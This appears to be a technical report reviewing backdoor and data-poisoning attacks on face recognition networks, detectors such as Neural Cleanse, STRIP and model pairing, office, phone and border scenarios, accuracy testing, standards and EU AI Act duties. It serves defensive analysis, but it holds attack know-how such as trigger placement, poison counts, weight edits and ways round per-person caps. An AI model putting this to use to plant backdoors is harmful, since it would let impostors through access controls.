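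If Wenger and colleagues trained one model for each target, their results in the table mean that Neural Cleanse detected six of the ten models for the dot stickers, three for the tape, one for the sunglasses and none for the other objects. A bandana covers much of the face, so the search may find no unusually small mask. But size can't explain why Neural Cleanse also missed every model with a tattoo trigger, since the tattoos were about as small as the earrings.

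Fine-Pruning, from Liu and colleagues, is meant to remove the backdoor without finding the trigger. It deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, then retrains the network on clean images. Wenger and colleagues left it out of their tests because it requires developers to have data they know is clean.

### Searching for real accessories

A computed patch is hard to interpret because it may look nothing like the attacker's sunglasses. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, therefore search a catalogue of real accessories. They trained 50 backdoored DeepID classifiers on the YouTube data that Chen and colleagues used, each with a different trigger, such as a hat, a bow tie, a fake moustache, a mask or sunglasses in a particular colour. They pasted each trigger faintly into 500 images, about 0.08% of the data,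 and the backdoors succeeded 99% of the time on average.

The search first computes a change to the pixels that pushes 200 clean faces towards the target label, while penalising large changes and sharp edges. It then slides each accessory in the catalogue over this pattern to find the position and size that fit best. Finally, it pastes each accessory onto clean faces at that position and size, and ranks the accessories by how often the network gives the target label. The catalogue contained objects similar but not identical to the attacker's, such as a different model of red sunglasses.

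The search ranked an object of the right kind and colour in its top five 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search that tried every object in many positions. When Raj and colleagues added 101 unrelated objects to the catalogue, the figures were 68% and 38%. For ten backdoors that required two accessories together, the figures were 20% and 0%. Wrong accessories returned by the search also often activated the backdoor. In 92% of the single-accessory cases, the retrieved object activated the backdoor more than 80% of the time.

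These figures assume that the developers already know the network has a backdoor and who the target is. To find out, they would have to repeat the search for every person. In a test on ten clean and ten backdoored networks, this method detected 94% of the backdoors but also flagged half of the clean networks. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 2% of the flagged models would be backdoored. Raj and colleagues suggest that the false alarms come from accidental backdoors, accessories that happen to make the network identify many people as the same person. Such an accessory would also be a security problem, but a flag is weak evidence that anyone tampered with a company's data.

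All the accessories in these tests were digital, and the networks were closed-set classifiers. Raj and colleagues didn't test an attacker who deliberately picks an object unlikely to be in the catalogue.

### Detecting a backdoor from fewer images

Detectors such as Neural Cleanse can fail when few samples were poisoned, because the trigger's effect is weak compared with the natural features of a class. They can also flag a clean model because one of its classes is easy to recognise. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) addresses both problems by suppressing each class's natural features during the search for a trigger.

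They explain the idea with a linear classifier that gives an input *y* the score w·y for each class. In a class without poison, the weights are a combination of the clean training images:

w = Σ γ<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>i</sub>

In the target class, the poison adds another term:

w = Σ γ<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>i</sub> + α·b

where *b* is an image with the trigger. Suppose the search may only use inputs perpendicular to all the clean images of the class. The highest possible score for an unpoisoned class is then zero. For the target class, something remains, namely the part of α·b that clean images can't reproduce. In a deep network, the method learns from ten clean pictures per class which internal features identify the class, then penalises the search for using them.

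Yang and colleagues added this penalty to several detectors, including MMBD, which searches for the input that gives a class the largest lead over the next highest class. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, with poison counts calculated from the poisoning rates. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target class. The row without an attack gives the share of tests in which the method correctly found no backdoor.

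| Attack | MMBD | MMBD with penalty | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 96% | 72% | 70% |
| Patch on any class, 50 images | 82% | 92% | 90% | 100% |
| Patch on one class, 50 images | 66% | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| The same, plus 50 correctly labelled images with the patch | 40% | 70% | 48% | 66% |

In the last row, the attacker also puts the patch on 50 pictures from other classes and leaves their labels unchanged, so the network learns to respond to the patch only on pictures from the chosen class. These extra pictures made the backdoor considerably harder to find with every method in the table.

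Two other detectors also work less well at low poisoning rates. Their developers had reported detecting 95% and 100% of *BadNets* backdoors at a poisoning rate of 5%. At 0.1%, Yang and colleagues measured detection rates of 54% and 72%, and the second detector also flagged every clean model unless they changed its threshold. Each figure comes from only ten models, tested five times each.

Neural Cleanse detected at least 90% of the backdoors that used small digital patches and 50 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. It detected at most 60% of the models backdoored with worn objects, although these had almost three times as many poisoned images. The networks and data also differed, but a small number of poisoned images was evidently not the main reason the worn-object backdoors were harder to detect.

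Yang and colleagues also tested attacks designed to defeat their method. In one, the target class was "dog" and the trigger was made of pieces of a dog's face, so it shared the natural features that the method suppresses. MMBD with the penalty still detected 90% to 100% of these backdoors. All their tests used digital triggers on pictures of objects, animals or road signs.

Applying the method to a face classifier of 1,283 people would take 12,830 clean photographs and a separate search for each person. If the backdoor works for only one impostor and one victim, there would be more than 1.6 million pairs to search. Unnervik and colleagues raise this objection to a related detector. A finished extractor has no list of classes, so the developers would first have to decide which embeddings to search for.

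### Checking each picture

STRIP checks pictures while the system is in use. It blends each incoming picture with a series of random clean ones and classifies the blends. For an ordinary face, the answers should vary. If the picture contains a strong trigger, the network keeps giving the target label. STRIP measures the variation by the entropy of the output probabilities,

H = −Σ p·log p

and flags the picture if the average over the blends is low.

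STRIP needs some clean pictures and the network's output probabilities, but not its weights. It works only if the trigger survives being blended with another picture. Wenger and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of clean pictures, and STRIP detected 11% to 41% of the pictures of people wearing a trigger object. They explain that a real object fades into the other photograph, while a bright digital patch stays visible. A backdoor trained on faint glasses might be easier to detect, since it may still respond when blending weakens them, but they didn't test this. A system that compares embeddings has no class probabilities, so STRIP would have to be changed to check it.

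In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) detect poisoned pictures with general-purpose AI models that can describe images. They asked five commercial models to look for stickers, unnatural makeup, accessories that seem digitally inserted and other suspicious details. They counted a picture as poisoned if at least three of the five models reported such a detail. The same check can screen training data or faces at the camera.

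The test used 100 pictures from each of three collections, including 10 to 17 poisoned ones per collection. A majority vote among the models found every poisoned picture, but it also flagged 5.6% of the clean pictures from PubFig and 1.2% of those from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The individual models' false alarm rates on PubFig ranged from 0% to 47.8%.

With ten detections out of ten, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. At the PubFig false alarm rate, the check would flag about 33,000 of 600,000 clean images, and reviewers would have to find 57 poisoned images among them. Newer models might raise fewer false alarms, but the check might still miss physical triggers. All the triggers tested were digital, and the instructions ask about accessories that look inserted or inconsistent. Real sunglasses in a photograph may not look that way.

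Wahida and colleagues also try to repair the flagged pictures. An algorithm changes the pixels step by step until a classifier gives the person's true name, and this succeeded every time. However, the classifier must have been trained only on clean data, and the algorithm must be given the true name in advance, which is what a face recognition system at a door is meant to determine. Such an algorithm can also succeed without removing the trigger, by changing the classifier's answer in the same way that an adversarial example does.

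### Comparing two networks

Unnervik and colleagues designed their defence for systems that compare embeddings. It runs each face through two networks from different sources and checks whether their outputs agree. If the first network has a backdoor that makes it mistake Bruce Lee for Rowan Atkinson, the second should still recognise Lee.

Two networks normally give the same face completely different numbers, so their embeddings have to be made comparable. Unnervik and colleagues do this with a single linear step:

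e′ = W·e + c

Here *e* is the first network's embedding. The matrix *W* and the vector *c* are fitted so that *e′* is as close as possible to the second network's embedding of the same photograph. About 13,000 unlabelled face photographs are enough, and the fitting takes seconds. In use, the system raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between *e′* and the second network's embedding falls below a threshold. Neither network has to be clean, as long as they don't share a backdoor.

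The table gives results at three thresholds, each chosen to flag a certain share of clean pictures. The ranges cover different pairs of networks and two digital triggers.

| Clean pictures flagged | Triggered pictures missed, pairs with a backdoor | Triggered pictures flagged, pairs without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.5–91.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.6–49.3% | 0–4.2% |
| 5% | 0–12.8% | 13.3–31.1% |

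At the 1% setting, the method missed 22% of the triggered pictures on average and would raise about ten false alarms a day at a door with 1,000 daily entries. It missed fewer triggered pictures at the 5% setting, but clean pairs of networks also disagreed about up to 31% of them, so some of the alarms come from the pattern covering part of the face rather than from a backdoor. Ordinary sunglasses or masks might have the same effect, but Unnervik and colleagues didn't test any.

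Unnervik and colleagues argue that more effective backdoors should be easier to detect, because the triggered face moves farther from its normal position. They also argue that an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in both networks, with the same trigger and the same two people, but they did not run such an attack. It may be easier than it sounds, because if two suppliers train on the same poisoned public collection, both networks could learn the same backdoor without the attacker having access to either supplier.

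### Combinations without a test

The next table compares the conditions of these tests. Poison counts marked "about" are calculated.

| Defence | Trigger | System | Poisoned images | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older defences, as tested on worn objects | Real objects | Classifier of ten people | About 143 | No |
| Cleaning with verified images | Digital | Classifier of objects | 500 | Discussed, not tested |
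| Search through accessories | Digital accessories | Classifier of 1,283 people | 500 | No |
| Suppressing natural features | Digital | Classifiers of objects and signs | About 50 at the lowest rate | Yes |
| Vote of five AI models | Digital | Mostly face pictures | 10 to 17 in 100 pictures | No |
| Model pairing | Digital | Face matcher | About 33 | No |

None of these tests uses real objects against a system that compares faces, or real objects that appear in only a small share of the target's training pictures. Chen and colleagues' door example involves both. The only attacks in the table that adapt to the defence are digital ones on pictures of objects.

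The tests also don't cover attacks on face recognition that don't require poisoning the extractor's training images. In an enrolment attack with a printed trigger, the network is clean, so filtering its training data or inspecting its weights would find nothing. When an attacker edits the weights so that the network treats two people as one, there is no trigger for Neural Cleanse or STRIP to detect.

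Model pairing might detect such an edit, but the two networks would disagree less than with an ordinary backdoor. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the edit moves person A from (1, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0). The cosine similarity between the two positions is about 0.71, whereas a backdoor that moved A to B would reduce it to zero. Whether 0.71 is low enough to be flagged depends on how closely the two networks agree on ordinary faces.

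## What the findings mean for access control

Whether a backdoor is worth planting depends on who trains the network, who controls enrolment and how easily an impostor could get in by other means. These conditions differ between offices, phones and border crossings.

### An office door

If a company of 1,000 people trains its own classifier on 20 photographs of each employee, any insider who collects or labels those photographs can poison them. The insider can target a manager, whose name is already in the training data, so no accomplice has to enrol. The impostor then gets the manager's permissions, which may go far beyond the insider's own.

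Poisoned images are easier to notice in a data set this small. Adding 57 images would raise the manager's total from 20 to 77 while everyone else still had 20, so a simple count would expose the attack. In Chen and colleagues' data, the number of images per person varied too much for a count to reveal the poison. An insider could instead replace the manager's real photographs, but then the door might stop recognising the manager. Nobody has tested how few images would be enough in a data set like this.

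If the company buys a face matcher that is already trained, it uses the staff photographs only for enrolment, not for training. The supplier could still plant an all-to-one backdoor, but an accomplice on the staff would then have to enrol wearing the trigger.

The antispoofing check looks for photographs and masks, so it may let through a live person in glasses. A receptionist who knows the manager is probably a bigger obstacle. The insider also has simpler options, such as holding the door open, lending a badge or, with access to the staff records, enrolling the stranger under an invented name. But comparing the door records with the payroll would expose an invented employee and not a backdoor, so a backdoor suits an intruder who wants to come back for months or years.

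### A phone or a payment app

Phone owners enrol their own faces, and the manufacturer or its supplier trains the network. An all-to-one backdoor won't unlock a stolen phone because the owner didn't enrol wearing the trigger. The thief would need a master face, which rarely works on modern extractors, or edited weights, which work only for people chosen in advance. Phones also accept a passcode, so a thief who has watched the owner type it can skip the face check.

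A gang could do more with a payment app that compares faces on a company's servers. One member could open an account while wearing the trigger, and the others could then pass the account's face checks. But the first member could usually pass those checks in person, so the backdoor helps only when that member is unavailable or unwilling.

Criminals already have easier methods than backdoor attacks. NIST reports that ID.me, an American identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. NIST doesn't report how many succeeded. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service's checks, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

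### A border gate

An automated gate compares the traveller with their passport photograph, so they enrolled when they applied for the passport, perhaps years earlier. An all-to-one backdoor would need the trigger in that photograph, and passport offices generally reject hats and sunglasses. Even if an office accepted the photograph, the trigger might no longer work by the time the traveller reached the gate. In the sticky-note trial, the survival rate fell from about 70% to 20% from one day to the next.

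Edited weights are the more serious threat here. They let two chosen people use each other's passports without a trigger. Someone at the supplier, or an intruder who can replace the model file, could make the edit. The passport's digital signature would be valid, so only an officer who looked at the photograph, or a separate check such as fingerprints, would be likely to stop someone using the other's passport.

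An attacker could more simply borrow a lookalike's passport or apply for one with a morphed photograph, which blends two faces so that both people can match it. Neither method requires access to the gate's software. Morphing is much harder where officials take the photograph themselves, but editing the model's weights would still work there.

### What an accomplice gains from a shared trigger

In an all-to-one attack on an office, the accomplice is an employee who already has access. They could let an intruder in through a side door, so poisoning a neural network seems unnecessary.

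A shared trigger also lets any number of people use the accomplice's identity, at any hour, without the accomplice being there or knowing who they are. The log records the same name each time, so an investigator can't tell how many people came in. The accomplice may have a good alibi for every visit.

Even so, the visitors get only the accomplice's permissions, and they lose that access when the company deletes the accomplice's record. The log also makes the accomplice the first suspect. Where badges are easy to copy, a copied badge would have much the same advantages. The objection to the all-to-one attack is therefore strong for an ordinary office.

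It is much weaker against a backdoor in a classifier, because the log records a manager who knows nothing about the attack, and the insider can open rooms they previously could not.

### Why an accuracy test misses the backdoor

Suppose a supplier advertises a false match rate of one in a million, based on a test that found ten false matches among ten million pairs of photographs of different people. If nobody in the photographs wore the glasses that act as the trigger, a backdoored network that matches any two people wearing them could have produced the same result.

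A few photographs with the trigger would make little difference. Let *t* be the share of test photographs that contain it, and *q* the false match rate between different people who both wear it. If the testers pair photographs at random, they will measure

false match rate = (1 − t²)·10⁻⁶ + t²·q

The share is squared because an all-to-one backdoor acts only when both photographs contain the trigger. The table uses a *q* of 1, on the assumption that the backdoor always works in that case.

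| Test photographs with the trigger | Measured false match rate | False matches in ten million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0001 in a million | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 in a million | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 101 in a million | 1,010 |

A trigger has to appear in about one photograph in a thousand before it doubles the measured rate. Testing more ordinary photographs doesn't help, because it only measures the one-in-a-million rate more precisely.

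An impostor's chance of matching while wearing the glasses depends mainly on *q*. When a door system compares a face against 1,000 enrolled employees, a stranger without the trigger has about a 0.1% chance of matching somebody. If an accomplice has enrolled with the trigger and *q* is 20%, as in the sticky-note trial across two days, an impostor wearing the trigger is at least 200 times as likely to match. A system with such a low false match rate would probably use a stricter threshold than the trial did, so *q* might be lower.

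Le Roux and colleagues ran this kind of accuracy test on extractors they had poisoned. Following NIST's guidelines, they plotted the false rejection rate against the false match rate. Apart from two that failed to learn ordinary face recognition properly, the backdoored extractors performed about as well as clean ones, even where the backdoor worked every time.

NIST distinguishes backdoors from availability poisoning, which is easier to notice because it makes a model worse at everything, so it usually shows up in standard accuracy measures.

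A buyer could test for backdoors by photographing different people in the same accessory. Twenty people in one pair of glasses form 190 pairs of different people. At a false match rate of one in a million, the testers should expect no false matches, while a backdoor that works 20% of the time would produce about 38. They would also need to try similar glasses for comparison, because clean extractors can confuse people who wear the same accessory. Testing fifty accessories this way would take 1,000 photographs, which is feasible, but a supplier who planted a backdoor could easily have chosen an accessory that the buyer didn't test.

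### What the standards test

NIST's face recognition evaluations are the best-known independent tests of these products. Developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs they have never seen, which prevents them from tuning the software to the test. But the photographs are ordinary ones and NIST doesn't inspect the training data, so a good result is weak evidence that the software has no backdoor. A dishonest supplier could also sell a different model from the one it submitted.

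ISO/IEC 30107 is the international standard for presentation attacks, which antispoofing checks are meant to stop. Its part on testing describes how a laboratory should present prints, masks and similar objects and report how often the system accepts each type as a live person. Wearing a trigger fits the standard's definition of a presentation attack, but the laboratory has to choose its test objects without knowing what the attacker's trigger looks like. The standard does not cover poisoned training data or video injected behind the camera.

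The antispoofing networks that Le Roux and colleagues poisoned accepted nearly every spoof with the trigger. On ordinary pictures, their equal error rates were between 2.0% and 5.5%, compared with 2.8% and 4.5% for the two clean networks. A laboratory that tested only the usual prints and screens would have had no reason to fail them.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, covers poisoning, but NIST describes it as voluntary guidance, and it sets no test that a product must pass. For targeted poisoning, NIST suggests access controls on training data, checks on the data, and records of where it came from and whether anyone has changed it. For backdoors, NIST lists ways to filter the data, reconstruct the trigger and inspect the model, and notes that most of these methods were designed for classifiers and fixed triggers. It calls protection against poisoned models from suppliers "a critical open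 problem". The taxonomy's discussion of backdoors doesn't distinguish between systems that compare faces and classifiers.

Some of the defences on NIST's list come with a mathematical guarantee. One type splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote, so a poisoned image can change only one model's vote. Each changed vote can cut the correct name's lead over the manager by two. To withstand 57 poisoned images, the correct name would therefore need a lead of more than 114 votes, which requires at least 115 models. With 20 photographs of each employee, most of those models would be trained without any photographs of a given person.

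### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The article doesn't specify a test for backdoors or how much poisoning a system should withstand, though it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

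These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some kinds of biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

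The date is irrelevant for most face recognition doors because the Act doesn't class them as high-risk biometric systems. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives examples that fall outside the category, including systems for entering secure areas in office buildings, unlocking a smartphone, logging in to a bank account and even controlling staff access to critical electricity infrastructure.

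The category is meant for remote identification, which picks people out without their active involvement. Recital 54 of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the risk of biased and discriminatory results as the reason for the category. A person who steps up to a door takes part knowingly, so the exclusion makes sense on those grounds, but it leaves out many of the systems that an impostor would most like to fool.

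The Commission's reading isn't final. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day describes the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 as non-binding but expects the authorities to use them as a benchmark. A border gate that only compares travellers with their own passports also does verification, which the biometrics category excludes. The Act has a separate category for border control, with an exception for checking travel documents, so a gate that also searches a list of wanted people could be treated differently.

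Where Article 15 does apply, a provider may be able to meet the article's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. The European Parliament and Council confirm this in the amendment, as long as the product's declaration of conformity covers the same requirements. How thoroughly anyone checks for poisoned training data may then depend on how assessors interpret this general law.

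### Controls an organisation can use

None of the studies covered here tested a complete set of organisational controls against a backdoor. The table separates conclusions supported by experiments from those based only on reasoning.

| Control | Attack it makes harder | Attack it leaves open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and checksums for data and models | Swapped images or model files | Poison added before the first checksum | Reasoned; researchers measured the exposure of web collections |
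| Cap on images per person | Many poisoned images under one name | Poison spread over many names | Indirect; one experiment varied the poisoning rate |
| Supervised enrolment without accessories | All-to-one attacks and printed patches | Poisoned classifiers and edited weights | Indirect; tests with the trigger on one side only |
| Card or PIN as well as a face | Impersonation of someone who isn't involved | An accomplice who shares the card or PIN | Reasoned |
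| Periodic re-enrolment | Triggers in old reference photographs | A backdoor in the network itself | Reasoned |

A checksum won't reveal a backdoor that was already in a supplier's model when somebody computed the checksum. Records of who added and labelled each image are more useful against an insider, especially if a second person has to approve changes. They also help after an attack. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces a detected attack back to the training images responsible, provided the company has kept them.

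Le Roux and colleagues recommend training extractors on many people and limiting the number of images of each. They base this on their own experiment, in which an attack with 2,900 poisoned images under one name worked and one with 580 did not. A limit of 500 images per person would have kept the attack below the 580 that failed, but they didn't train an extractor with that limit.

The master face experiments suggest that an attacker could get around a cap on images per person. Because the labels were shuffled, no single person had a large number of poisoned images, yet triggered faces still matched each other, which is all that an all-to-one attack needs. The experiments used a poisoning rate of 5%, though, and nobody has tested whether a few thousand shuffled images would be enough.

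For a classifier, capping the number of photographs per person reduces the poison but may not remove it. If the manager has 90 real photographs and 57 poisoned ones, a random selection of 100 would still contain about 39 poisoned images. With 6,060 real photographs, it would contain about one. A company with few photographs of each person would do better to check them all. For 1,000 employees with 20 photographs each, a few people could compare all 20,000 with the names within days.

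Supervised enrolment keeps the trigger out of the stored photograph, but it isn't a complete defence. In the closest tests, where only the impostor's face carried a trigger or patch, master face attacks usually failed, but computed patches worked well on some models. People who need glasses can take them off for the enrolment photograph, but religious head coverings and medical devices need an exception, and staff can't reliably spot makeup chosen as a trigger. Asking people to remove glasses at the door too would block worn triggers aimed at a classifier, though it would cause some daily inconvenience.

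A second factor, such as a card or PIN, works even if the face check fails completely. It helps most when the impostor is posing as a manager who isn't involved, because the manager won't lend out a card as an accomplice would. Even an accomplice's card can be in only one place at a time, while a PIN can be shared with any number of people. A company worried about shared identities should therefore prefer a card that is hard to copy.

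Unsupervised re-enrolment could help an attacker. The sticky note worked much better when both pictures were taken on the same day, so an accomplice who renewed their own photograph just before the impostor's visit would make the attack more likely to succeed. Supervised re-enrolment replaces a reference photograph that may contain a trigger, but it doesn't remove a backdoor from the network, which would accept the trigger again at the next unsupervised enrolment.

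A company can partly remedy the log problem too, by keeping the door camera's pictures for a few weeks and comparing entries with other records. If the manager's face opens a door in London while the manager's card opens one in Paris, somebody should look at the pictures. Keeping them creates a privacy risk, and the comparison catches only impostors who come while other records show the real person is somewhere else.
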